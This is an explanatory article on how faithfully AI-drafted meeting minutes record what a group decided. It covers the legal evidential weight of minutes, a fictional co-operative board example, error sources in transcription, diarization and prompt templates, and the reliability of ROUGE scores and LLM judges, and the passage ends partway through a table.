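# How Faithful AI-Generated Meeting Minutes Are to What a Group Decided

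## What are minutes, and what would make them faithful?

Minutes are the written record of who attended a meeting, what the group decided and, in some traditions, the main points of discussion. Once the group formally approves them, they become minutes of record, the official account that members, auditors and courts consult later. Traditionally a secretary writes them from notes, but software now writes many of the first drafts. It records the meeting, transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces a summary and often a list of decisions and tasks. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, a Microsoft study of AI meeting assistants, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) write that these assistants are used in millions of business meetings a day and that organisations increasingly treat their output as an authoritative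 record.

AI-drafted minutes can be fluent and well organised but wrong about what the group decided. Checking this takes some care because minutes are supposed to leave things out, and people disagree about how much.

### A made-up example

In a fictional meeting, the five-member board of a housing co-operative, which decides by majority vote, is discussing a quote for a new boiler from a firm called Northgate. The chair, who does most of the talking, says "Sounds like we're going with Northgate, then." Priya says "Only if the asbestos survey is clean." Lena, who speaks only once in the meeting, objects to the cost and asks the board to note her objection. Tom and the fifth member add nothing, and the chair moves on to the next item without a vote. Nobody gives Tom a task or mentions a deadline.

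Afterwards the members receive an AI draft, meaning minutes that software has produced and nobody has yet approved:

> The board approved Northgate's quote. Tom will sign the contract by Friday.

### Transcripts, summaries and two kinds of minutes

A single meeting can now produce several accounts. In *When every word is recorded* (2025), the law firm White & Case lists a recording, a machine transcript, an AI summary and the approved minutes, and warns that they can differ in wording, attribution and tone. A transcript records everything people said, in order, including asides and abandoned sentences. A summary condenses that for whoever wants it, and no rule fixes what it must contain. Minutes are also condensed, but someone who was not there should be able to learn from them what the group committed itself to. In *Do corporate minutes include chat messages*, another law firm, Allen Matkins,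 likens minutes to the notes or summary of a proceeding rather than a full transcript, and reports that a California appeal court refused to treat board members' chat messages as minutes.

A transcript of the boiler discussion would contain three remarks and no vote, so a patient reader could work out that the question was still open. Minutes should make this clear so that the reader doesn't have to infer it.

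People have long disagreed about how much of the discussion minutes should include. Under Robert's Rules of Order, the manual of procedure that many American societies and boards adopt, minutes record what the meeting did, not what people said, and summarising the discussion is "improper". The law and a group's own bylaws take precedence over these default rules. Jim Slaughter's *Minutes*, a checklist based on the manual's twelfth edition, sets out a spare format. An opening paragraph gives the kind of meeting, the date and whether the chair and clerk were present. Each subject then gets a paragraph with the mover's name, the wording of the main motion and its outcome.

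In a much-cited 1991 judgment, Justice Young held that "a minute is not a report", so minutes normally leave out speeches and arguments and seldom give reasons. Two Australian barristers, Hogan-Doran and Gration (2025), quote the judgment in *Minutes of directors' meetings* but think company boards' practice has since changed. They would now include the key points of discussion and, where appropriate, the reasons for a decision, partly because a court that finds no reason in the minutes may conclude that the directors had no legitimate one. A guide on the Woodland Schools website similarly recommends that nonprofit boards use "summary minutes", which add the main points of discussion to what "action minutes" record, because oversight bodies want evidence that the board exercised due diligence.

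*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia, recommends a "happy medium" between bare resolutions and long narration. It advises boards to record abstentions and votes against a resolution, but generally to leave out who argued what. One reason is that directors sometimes argue for a view they do not hold, to make sure the board has tested it.

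What counts as an error depends on the kind of minutes. Leaving out a remark made in debate is not an error in action minutes, but it may be a serious one in summary minutes. Recording a decision that the group did not make is an error in both.

### What signed minutes prove

Errors in minutes matter more than errors in most office paperwork because the law gives minutes special weight as evidence. In the United Kingdom, section 248 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to minute all proceedings at its directors' meetings and keep the minutes for at least ten years. Officers in default commit an offence. Under section 249, minutes authenticated by the chair of that meeting or the next one are evidence of the proceedings (in Scotland, "sufficient evidence"). The law then presumes, "until the contrary is proved", that the meeting was properly held, its proceedings duly took place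 and its appointments were valid.

Schedule 12 to the Local Government Act 1972 governs the minutes of councils in England and Wales. The person presiding signs the minutes at the same meeting or the next suitable one, and a court then receives them in evidence "without further proof", so nobody has to testify first that they are genuine. The Schedule also creates a rebuttable presumption that the meeting was duly convened and held and that the members present were qualified. This is narrower than the presumption for companies.

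Under California's *Corporations Code section 314*, as reproduced by Public.Law, minutes certified by the corporation's secretary are "prima facie evidence" that the board adopted a resolution, and of the other matters stated in them. Prima facie evidence is enough to establish a point unless someone rebuts it. Section 7215, as reproduced by the homeowners' association site FindHOALaw, applies the same rule to bodies that have members instead of shareholders. Stimmel Law notes in *Formalities, minutes and board procedures* that courts generally allow other evidence to rebut minutes.

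A group makes a decision when it accepts a proposal by its own rules, with whatever conditions it attaches. The minutes are evidence that this happened, and none of these provisions makes them the decision itself. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that a Norfolk council had acted unlawfully in granting planning consent for three wind turbines. According to *Strong constitution*, in Local Government Lawyer, one ground of the challenge was that the council's constitution broke the majority-voting rule in Schedule 12. Even perfect minutes of the committee's meeting could not have made the consent lawful, because the fault lay in the procedure behind it.

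So if the co-operative's chair signed the AI draft, the signature would be evidence of an approval the board never gave. The board hadn't decided informally either. Under Robert's Rules, a chair may ask whether there is "any objection" to an uncontroversial motion and declare it adopted if nobody objects, but a single objection sends it to debate and a vote. In the boiler discussion, the chair didn't ask this, one member attached a condition, and another objected. Hogan-Doran and Gration quote Justice Barrett, an Australian appeal judge, who calls it dangerous for a chair to end a discussion with "I think we are all agreed on that" unless some formality supplements it. Each member's support, opposition or abstention has to be clear enough to record.

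Signed minutes are still hard to rebut, as the directors of the building-materials company James Hardie discovered. The minutes of their February 2001 board meeting recorded that they had approved a draft announcement to the stock exchange about a restructuring. The announcement the company released was misleading, and the regulator took them to court. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Hellicar* (2012), the High Court of Australia had to decide whether the minutes were enough to prove the approval. The non-executive directors argued that they were not, because nobody had tabled the announcement, and pointed out that the minutes put events in the wrong order. But the directors had adopted the minutes themselves at a later meeting and, according to Mondaq's *James Hardie High Court decision*, admitted that they had missed the errors through lack of care.

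The directors lost in the High Court, which unanimously overturned a lower court's finding that the regulator had not proved the approval, as Mondaq's *High Court gives James Hardie directors the shove* (2012) reports. *The art and science of company minutes* (2026), by the law firm Corrs, notes that the minutes had been drafted before the meeting, and that the court held that neither this nor their proven mistakes necessarily made the rest of them inaccurate. That holding bears on any minutes drafted in advance or by a machine.

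Lawyers disagree about how hard it is to prove minutes wrong. Hogan-Doran and Gration write that the Australian presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company and its directors. Corrs denies that the burden moves and cites a 2021 decision of the Full Federal Court, under which a judge weighs the evidence for and against what the minutes record. Corrs has the more specific authority. On either view, anyone who disputes the minutes should have evidence against them.

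Under *Florida Statutes § 607.0824*, on FindLaw, a director of a Florida corporation who is present when the board takes an action is considered to have assented to it unless she objected at the outset to the meeting or to its dealing with that business, voted against the action, or abstained. Complaining about the cost halfway through the meeting doesn't meet any of these conditions. The boiler board never voted, so Lena had no chance to vote no, and minutes reporting an approval would place her among those who agreed.

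### Faithfulness and its four failures

Minutes are faithful to the degree that they include only what the meeting supports and omit nothing that would change the meaning of its decisions. Researchers who test meeting software usually score these two qualities separately and call only the first one faithfulness. Khairy and colleagues give an assistant's answers separate ratings from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, which requires every claim to have a basis in the transcript, and completeness, which requires that no material information be missing. *OSynth* (2026), which evaluates how well systems understand meetings over time, bases faithfulness only on whether the transcript or the surrounding workspace records support each claim, and measures missing content separately as recall.

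That division helps an engineer find which part of a system to repair, but it suits minutes less well. "Accept Northgate's quote" and "accept Northgate's quote if the asbestos survey is clean" authorise different acts, and someone who relies on the shorter version may sign a contract the board did not allow. A draft could omit the condition and still have a defensible source for every word.

The failure people tend to think of first is invention, where the minutes contain something the meeting does not support. The most serious kind is an invented decision or action item (a task that a named person supposedly took on). It probably comes more often from an idea that somebody floated and the draft recorded as settled than from nothing at all. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) gave the people checking their system's minutes the rule "Proposals are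 not decisions." Khairy and colleagues likewise distinguish overstating how final a decision was from fabricating an action item. A checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of how language models grade summaries, includes a test of whether the summary preserves the "certainty and status" of what people said. A summary fails this test if it presents a suggestion as a firm decision or a firm decision as a suggestion.

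Omission is harder to define because what belongs in the minutes depends on the tradition the group follows, although resolutions belong in all of them. Khairy and colleagues single out the selective omission of dissenting views as a failure that general-purpose grading methods tend to miss.

Caveats are the conditions, doubts, limits and recorded objections that qualify a decision or statement. Losing one is a kind of omission, but it deserves its own name because the statement it qualified stays in the minutes with a different meaning and misleads the reader. If a whole agenda item is missing, the reader learns nothing about it but may notice the gap.

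Misattribution means crediting a statement, a position or a task to the wrong person. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in dialogue summaries, defines it as speakers who are "swapped/misreferenced". It groups misattribution with changed meaning and material from outside the conversation under the label "hallucination". That label is too coarse for minutes, because a swapped name needs to be corrected while an invented vote needs to be deleted. Some of the paper's dialogues are between one person and an AI assistant, so they are simpler than a board meeting. Minutes of a meeting can also attribute one person's view to the whole group, an error that has no counterpart in a conversation between two speakers.

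The two sentences of the boiler draft manage all four.

| In the AI draft | At the meeting | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "The board approved" | The chair remarked on which way things seemed to be going; no vote took place | Invention (a decision) |
| "The board" | The remark was the chair's alone | Misattribution |
| "Northgate's quote", with no condition | Priya: only if the asbestos survey is clean | Lost caveat |
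| "Tom will sign the contract" | Tom took on no task | Invention (an action item) |
| "by Friday" | Nobody mentioned a deadline | Invention (a detail) |
| Nothing about Lena | She objected to the cost and asked the board to note it | Lost caveat, and the omission of her only contribution |

The categories overlap, which is harmless. "The board approved" both credits the wrong party and reports a decision that was never made, so correcting only the attribution ("the chair approved") would leave the invented decision in place. The only person the draft names is Tom, who did not agree to anything.

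### How accurate sentences make an unfaithful record

Suppose the software had written this:

> The board discussed Northgate's quote for the boiler. The chair said it sounded as though the board was going with Northgate.

Both sentences are true, and checking each against the recording would find no error, but almost any reader would still believe that the board had chosen Northgate. The draft keeps the one remark that points towards a decision and drops the two that point away from it. Layout can make this worse, since the same words mislead more under the heading "Decisions" than under "Matters still open". Giving each member space according to how much they said can also make it worse, because the chair talks most and the summary would be largely the chair's version of the meeting.

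Readers also draw conclusions from what minutes omit. Hogan-Doran and Gration describe a 2013 case in which directors testified that they had discussed certain important matters. Justice Murphy held that the lack of any mention in the minutes tended to show they had not, or had barely done so. In a 2019 case Justice Jagot was more cautious, saying that minutes are not transcripts and that the lack of a detailed record of discussion does not show that no discussion happened. The rulings are compatible if an omission counts for more when any competent secretary would have noted the matter, as seems likely for a condition on a contract.

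Adding more true sentences does not always make minutes more faithful. The Australian Institute of Company Directors warns that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. Two pages on boilers could easily make a reader miss the fact that nobody voted. Sood and colleagues score conciseness separately from faithfulness because a fact can be true and still not belong in the minutes.

The checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* allows some interpretation. It accepts "brief interpretive wrap-ups" if they follow plausibly from what participants said and nothing contradicts them. An earlier version was stricter, but the checklist had to match the judgements of human annotators, who accepted such summaries. That seems sensible for notes among colleagues, but minutes need a stricter rule about whether the group decided. If Priya and Lena had kept quiet, "the board is going with Northgate"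 would have been a fair interpretation of the discussion, even though the board had not decided.

### A faithful version

For a board that records discussion, a faithful entry might be:

> The board discussed Northgate's quote for the boiler replacement. The chair suggested that members favoured it. Priya said the board should go ahead only if the asbestos survey is clean. Lena objected to the cost and asked the board to note her objection. The board took no vote and assigned no tasks. The matter remains open.

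Many company secretaries would take the names out, in line with the Australian Institute of Company Directors' advice, and write "one member" for Priya. Little would be lost, because the minutes would still record the condition. Lena's case is less clear, because she asked for her contribution to be noted. According to Hogan-Doran and Gration, a director can insist that the minutes record a vote or an abstention, but whether they should note any other contribution on request depends on the circumstances. The board could therefore refuse Lena's request when it corrects and approves the minutes. It would at least know that it was refusing, whereas members who worked only from the AI draft would see no sign that she had spoken.

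Under Robert's Rules there is almost nothing to write, because nobody made a motion. A secretary could leave the boiler out or write "The board took no action on the boiler." Such minutes are also faithful, and much shorter. If the board wants Northgate, someone has to make a motion at a later meeting, and Priya can then propose her condition as an amendment. If the board adopts the amendment, her condition becomes part of the motion's wording, which even the briefest minutes have to record.

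## How does software turn speech into minutes, and where do errors enter?

Most meeting tools first turn the recording into text (speech recognition), work out which stretches came from the same voice (diarization) and put names to the voices. A language model then receives the labelled transcript with instructions for writing minutes, and a person may edit the draft. Some newer systems recognise words and separate voices in a single model, but they make the same kinds of error. Each step works from the output of the one before, so an early mistake usually reaches the minutes and looks the same as the correct parts.

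### What the microphone never picks up

A recording of the boiler discussion contains only what members said aloud, close enough to a microphone, while it was running. If Tom shook his head when the chair said "Sounds like we're going with Northgate, then", the transcript doesn't show it. For a vote by show of hands, the audio might contain "All in favour?", four seconds of silence and "Thank you", which doesn't establish whether the motion passed or who opposed it. Chat messages in a video call reach the minutes only if the tool collects them separately. A whispered aside may be too faint to recognise, and the recording misses anything members agree after someone stops it.

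A transcript can also lose whom a speaker was talking to. If the chair had looked at Tom and said "Can you sign it?", the words alone wouldn't show whose task it was. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, tested how well people and models identify the addressee in the AMI corpus, a widely used set of recordings in which four people play the members of a design team. Volunteers who watched two meetings picked the right addressee for 67% of utterances, though they were not native English speakers, so this figure may be low. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had the video and sound, managed 61%, and 64% once the researchers added labels showing where the speaker was looking, which a transcript doesn't record.

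### Misheard words

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. It adds up the words a system substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words people actually spoke (N):

(S + D + I) / N

If the software transcribes Priya's "Only if the asbestos survey is clean" as "Oh, the asbestos survey is clean", it makes one substitution and one deletion in seven words, an error rate of 29%. Dropping two "ums" from another seven-word sentence would give the same rate. But the first transcript turns Priya's condition into a statement that the survey is clean, and the text would contain no sign of the error for a later step to detect.

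Error rates on real meetings are still high when the only microphone is across the room. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested commercial transcription services on 129 English-language office meetings, using audio from a single distant microphone for each. People talked over each other for about 30% of the speech. Word error rates ran from 30% for ElevenLabs to 39% for OpenAI's transcription service, and added background noise raised the range to 36–50%. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current systems on 33 hours of mostly Chinese and English audio, including meetings, podcasts and dinner parties, and found error rates between 22% and 40%. Its recordings were chosen to cover difficult conditions, so an orderly meeting with good microphones should do better.

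These percentages overstate how much meaning goes missing. In Fukuda and colleagues' study, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 24% even with a headset microphone on every participant, but many of the errors were dropped fillers and false starts. Replacing the human transcripts with Whisper's made little difference to how well language models followed who was talking to whom. Vispute and colleagues add that the measure can penalise a system for writing overlapping remarks in a different but equally valid order. For minutes, it would be more useful to know how often recognition loses a "not", an "only if" or a sum of money. An overall word error rate doesn't show this, or that recognition is worse for some accents and dialects than for others.

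### Words nobody said

Speech recognisers can also write sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), the best-known study of this problem, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short audio segments, nearly 40 hours, through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The recordings were interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but Whisper added a line about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

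The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts affected, 38% contained something they classed as harmful, such as violence, made-up names and relationships, or false authority (for instance, "Thank you for watching!"). They found candidates by looking for differences between two runs, so they would have missed any invented text that was the same in both. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and invented text was more likely in segments with a larger share of silence or background noise.

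When Koenecke and colleagues re-tested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison was biased against Whisper, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed. The other services might have failed on different ones.

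Later tests suggest that recognisers other than Whisper also produce text when there is no speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of recognising whispered speech, three newer systems, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, wrote text for 25–29% of files that contained only noise. Whisper still does this too. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues, in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), got text from Whisper large-v3 for 40.3% of non-speech clips. On another test set, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals. Other recognisers may also pick up Whisper's faults, since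 developers trained some of them, such as Distil-Whisper, on its transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

The gap between 40% and 87% shows how much the rate depends on the choice of clips. None of these figures is a rate for meetings, which are mostly speech, but meetings do have pauses while people read a document or look for a file. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that the phrases Whisper tends to invent include repeated acknowledgments. If the chair pauses after "Sounds like we're going with Northgate, then" and the software fills the pause with "Okay", the transcript will appear to show consent.

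### Who was speaking

Diarization divides the recording into stretches and labels them "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Researchers score it with the diarization error rate, which is the total time that a system missed speech, marked speech when nobody was talking, or gave speech to the wrong speaker, divided by the total speech time. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 197 hours of audio in five languages. The best, PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech was the main source of error, followed by confusion between speakers, especially when there were many of them. A study by He and colleagues found rates from 11% to 40%. Vispute and colleagues measured a rate of 25% for PyannoteAI's system on the office meetings, but they counted every mistimed boundary as an error, whereas He and colleagues allowed half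 a second of leeway. Rates from different studies therefore can't be ranked against each other.

Overlapping speech harms accuracy the most. A study by He and colleagues compared utterances that nobody talked over with ones where other people were speaking for at least half the time. In the second group, the rate of misrecognised words was 27 to 39 percentage points higher, and the share of utterances credited to the wrong person was 4 to 19 points higher. The systems usually detected overlapped speech, assigning 71–93% of it to at least one speaker, but they assigned only 31–63% to the correct one. They also confused speakers with similar voices more often, even when those speakers took turns. Poor sound mainly made word recognition worse and had little effect on speaker attribution.

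People tend to talk over each other when they disagree, so this weakness could easily affect objections. If Lena starts speaking before Priya has finished, the transcript may read "Priya: Only if the asbestos survey is clean, and I object to the cost." Every word is right, but Lena's objection is attributed to Priya, so the transcript shows one member with reservations instead of two.

### Putting names to voices

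The tool has to replace labels such as "Speaker 3" with names for the minutes to be useful. On a video call, it can often use the account each person joined from, but this fails when several people share a laptop in a meeting room. Otherwise, it can compare each voice with stored voiceprints (numerical summaries of how a person sounds) or guess names from remarks such as "Thanks, Priya".

Vispute and colleagues tested voiceprints by running all 129 meetings in sequence and checking whether each person kept one identity throughout. Twelve people took part, but the software ended up with between 14 and 75 identities, depending on which service supplied the transcript. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, letting overlapping speech into the voiceprints raised the error rate for words credited to a lasting identity from 41% to 68%, presumably because a voiceprint made from two people matches neither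 of them well. The researchers work for Foyer, whose own product beat the commercial services in the comparison, though the paper reports that an open academic system did better on the office meetings. The software started without voice samples, so a board that registers its members' voices in advance has an easier problem.

In this set-up, a speaker stayed "unknown" if their voice matched no stored voiceprint and there was too little usable audio of them. Lena speaks only once, so her line might read "Unknown speaker: I object to the cost", and a secretary would have to remember who said it.

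### Fitting an hour into a page

An average one-hour meeting produces about 20,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, according to *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025). Models that accept long inputs can process the whole transcript at once, although they may miss content in the middle. Tools built on smaller models may split the transcript, summarise each part and merge the summaries. If the split falls just after the chair's remark, the first summary might record that the board is going with Northgate and the second that Priya raised an asbestos survey. The merged summary then contains both facts but not the connection between them.

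Minutes leave out most of the transcript. In the English project meetings that Shinde and colleagues used as a test set, transcripts averaged about 6,550 words and the human-written minutes about 430, roughly a fifteenth as long. Some pipelines choose what to keep before writing anything. The one in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) extracts facts, ranks them by importance and plans an outline. Its instructions are to score decisions 8–10 and "important supporting points" 6–7. A pipeline like this could rate the chair's remark as a decision and Priya's condition as a supporting point, then drop the condition when space runs short.

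### How a template can produce a decision

The prompt sets the format of the minutes, often as a fixed set of headings. The outline in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* has a "Key Decisions" heading that calls for each decision's makers, rationale and anticipated impact. A baseline prompt in the AutoMin challenge specifies "5 - 10 bullet points", whatever the meeting contained. A model told to list the decisions from the boiler discussion has one obvious candidate, the chair's remark. If the form has boxes for "Owner" and "Due date", the model may also add Tom and Friday.

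*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) is the closest test of this on meetings. Barali and Paudel counted the items of a given kind in each of 558 short documents, including excerpts from AMI meetings. For meetings, the items were next steps that a participant would take. They then asked eight open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) to list all the items, sometimes adding a format specification that required at least three or five entries. When a document contained fewer items than the minimum, the share of lists that were too long was 34.5% without the requirement and 55.4% with it. For the meeting excerpts alone, the share rose by 27.7 percentage points.

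One excerpt contained a single next step, to find out whether a kinetic power source could supply enough energy. A model called Olmo 3.1, required to list at least three next steps, gave that one twice in different words and added another about sharing pictures of device cases with the industrial designer. Across all the documents, most surplus entries were like the one about pictures, in that they came from the source but were not the kind of item the prompt asked for. In minutes, an error like this would turn a suggestion into an action item.

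Barali and Paudel also used 105 documents that contained no true item at all, which is closer to a meeting where nobody decided anything.

| Instruction to the model | Lists with at least one entry, though none was correct |
|---|---|
| List all the items, no minimum | 34.9% |
| At least one entry required | 42.3% |
| At least one entry required, and the software blocks an empty list | 82.4% |
| Same block, but "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |
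| At least one entry required, plus a line saying to list what is available if there are fewer | 31.8% |

The top row may matter most for ordinary minutes, because a plain request for a list produced false entries a third of the time. Adding the line about fewer items, however, made models more likely to miss true ones. In documents that contained some true items but fewer than the prompt required, models missed 24% of the true items with that line, compared with 17% when the prompt set no minimum. When the researchers automatically sent short lists back with an error message, as some software does by default, the share of lists that were too long rose from 10% to 69% for one model.

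A stronger model can fail in the same way. In *PhantomFill*, which used social-media posts and support tickets, Usman (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a post with thousands of likes and no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. The model invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to complete a form with a compulsory "sentiment" field. With an "insufficient evidence" option added, GPT-5.5 invented no reactions, but nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60–100% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the compulsory form.

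Neither experiment tested a compulsory "Decisions" heading on a meeting that reached no decision, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven for that case. The effect may also be weaker there, because the model can write "None" under a heading. With the support tickets, GPT-5.5 always made up an answer when it had to choose from a fixed list, but wrote "no quote available" where it could write freely. A compulsory menu offering only "Approved" or "Rejected" therefore seems riskier than a heading. Good prompts already allow for an empty result. The prompt in *Aleena* (2026), an assistant for research software teams, tells the model to leave a section empty if it has no content and not to invent facts. But Usman found that an instruction not to guess made no difference to four of six models when the form still required an answer.

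### Writing and editing

Even with a perfect transcript and a careful template, the model can introduce errors when it rewords what people said. Minutes are written in a formal, definite style. If the model changes the style without checking for a vote, a tentative remark like "Sounds like we're going with Northgate" becomes "The board approved Northgate's quote."

The person who edits the draft can make the same mistake. Suppose the software correctly wrote "The chair said it sounded as though the board was going with Northgate." A secretary who missed the meeting might tidy this into "The board agreed to proceed with Northgate", inventing a decision that was not in the AI draft. Someone who was in the room can add what no recording captured, such as Tom's shake of the head or the count of raised hands.

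## How is faithfulness measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Researchers usually judge an AI draft by comparing it with human-written reference minutes or by checking it against the transcript. Comparing it with reference minutes takes little effort but mostly measures wording. Checking it against the transcript comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but the result depends heavily on how strict the checker is. The most detailed evidence of this dependence comes from medical notes rather than minutes.

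### Comparing a draft with reference minutes

ROUGE, the most common overlap score, counts the words that an AI draft shares with the reference minutes. For single words (ROUGE-1), the formulas are:

recall = shared words / total words in the reference minutes

precision = shared words / total words in the AI draft

Recall falls when the draft lacks words that the reference contains, and precision falls when the draft adds words that the reference lacks. Researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

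Suppose the reference minutes of the boiler discussion read "The board has not approved Northgate's quote" (seven words) and the AI draft reads "The board approved Northgate's quote" (five). All five words of the draft appear in the reference, so precision is 5/5 = 1, recall is 5/7 = 0.71 and F1 is 0.83. A faithful draft that read "Members left the boiler decision open" would share only the word "the" with the reference, so its F1 would be 0.15.

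BERTScore is designed to compare meaning instead of spelling. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The score then pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. This gives "members" some credit for resembling "board", but the missing "not" is still only one word in the average.

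*What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) tested which errors such scores detect. Four graduate students marked the errors in 175 machine-written meeting summaries, and the paper reports how the scores correlated with those errors in the 35 summaries by one model. ROUGE-1 tended to be lower when information was missing (a correlation of −0.40, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). It had almost no correlation with invented content (0.05) or wrong references (−0.07), which include misattribution. BLEU, another word-overlap score, tended to be higher when the invented content was worse. In about a third of all the combinations of score and error type tested, the score either barely changed with the error or tended to rise with it.

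The scores may not respond reliably even to missing information. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, by some of the same researchers (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), found a correlation of 0.01 between ROUGE-1 and omissions in 170 summaries from five models.

Reference minutes are also only one person's version of the meeting. The corpus of project meetings used in AutoMin has up to eleven independently written sets of minutes for a single meeting, and a draft's score depends on which set the researchers choose. Format also affects the score. When Sood and colleagues compared six models, GPT-4o had the lowest average BERTScore, and its minutes were full of formatting that the references lacked.

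Reference texts can be unfaithful as well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' reference notes on medical consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections of notes averaged about 11 and 7 per note. The most common discrepancy was a missing fact, which is not always a fault because a good note is selective. But some notes turned a tentative remark into a definite diagnosis, and an AI draft that kept the doctor's "I think" would lose marks for differing from such a reference.

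### Asking a language model for a score

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the transcript and the draft and returns a score or verdict. It doesn't need reference minutes, and unlike a word count, it can in principle detect that the draft has dropped a "not".

AutoMin, a shared task in which research teams run their systems on the same meetings, used GPT-4 as its main judge in 2025. Only one team entered the minuting task that year, so the organisers, Shinde and colleagues, added the 2023 entries and a GPT-4 baseline for comparison. They had no funding for human ratings. GPT-4 scored the minutes from 1 to 5 on adequacy (whether they cover the main topics), fluency, grammatical correctness and relevance (whether they stick to important content). None of these criteria measures whether the minutes report decisions correctly, so fluent minutes that covered the boiler discussion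 could score well even if they reported an approval that never happened.

The prompt did require the judge to match the major points in the minutes with passages in the transcript, which might expose an invented decision. But it also required the judge to recheck its lowest score and confirm that it "cannot be higher", without requiring a similar check on whether a high score should be lower.

GPT-4 had already done badly as a judge in the 2023 edition, which did have human ratings. When comparing two systems, it preferred the same one as people less than two thirds of the time, and on some criteria its agreement was close to the 50% expected from guessing. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L did better. For 2025 the organisers wrote a more elaborate prompt that made the judge reason step by step, then compared its scores with the human ratings from 2023. The correlations were 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13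 for relevance, against about 0.3 for ROUGE-1. The judge's adequacy and relevance scores also had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, although adequacy is supposed to detect missing content and relevance is supposed to detect useless content.

BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the draft given the reference, had the highest correlation, about 0.5. But when the organisers recalculated it for the 2023 systems' minutes of European Parliament sessions, the new scores correlated negatively with the ones they had published two years before.

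The judge may also give higher scores to minutes from its own model family. On the project meetings, it gave GPT-4's 2023 minutes an average adequacy score of 4.0 and team Synapse's minutes 2.3, although their ROUGE-1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.43. GPT-4's minutes may have been better in ways that word overlap doesn't measure, but Shinde and colleagues think the judge is probably biased towards its own family's style and phrasing.

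The judge did pass one accidental test. The organisers found that 45 sets of minutes had been attached to the wrong meetings. The judge gave these an average of 1.2 for adequacy, compared with 4.6 for correctly matched minutes. ROUGE scores also separated the two groups, because minutes of a different meeting use different words. Detecting mismatched minutes is much easier than detecting a wrong outcome in minutes of the right meeting.

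### Looking for one kind of error at a time

Newer judges are probably better than GPT-4, which is now an old model, but part of the problem was asking for several broad scores at once. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp found that a model checking for many kinds of error together tended to give them all similar scores and confuse their definitions. Their evaluator, MESA, runs GPT-4o separately for each of eight error types, including omission, hallucination and repetition. For each type, the model lists possible errors, rates their severity and then assigns a score from 0 to 5. In the fullest version, several copies of the model challenge each other's answers.

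MESA followed human judgement more closely than the earlier methods, but it was best at detecting repetition, which is among the errors that matter least in minutes. In its strongest version, the correlation with human annotations was −0.69 for repetition, −0.33 for hallucination and −0.27 for omission. More negative values are better because the score should fall when an error is present.

A different problem is that one severe error can lower MESA's overall score only slightly. MESA averages the eight error scores, with a weight of 1.1 for hallucination and 0.9 for repetition, and converts the result to a mark out of 10. By that formula, a summary with the worst possible hallucination score and no other fault would get 8.8, assuming the model was equally confident about all eight error types. That might be reasonable for a summary people only skim, but it is too high for minutes that invent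 a decision, even if they are well organised.

### Checking each claim

Fact-by-fact checking avoids some of this averaging. The checker splits a draft into single claims and tests each against the transcript. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the transcript supports. The boiler draft contains three claims: the board approved the quote, Tom will sign the contract, and he will sign it by Friday. The transcript supports none of them, so the draft scores 0 out of 3. Unlike an adequacy score of 2 out of 5, the claim-by-claim results also show a secretary which sentences to correct.

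Sood and colleagues at Ulster University used this method and checked how well it worked. As the judge, they chose Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from a different family than the models writing the minutes, to avoid the favouritism seen in AutoMin. Two people independently re-labelled 741 of its decisions about single facts, taken from 30 meetings. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

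| Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
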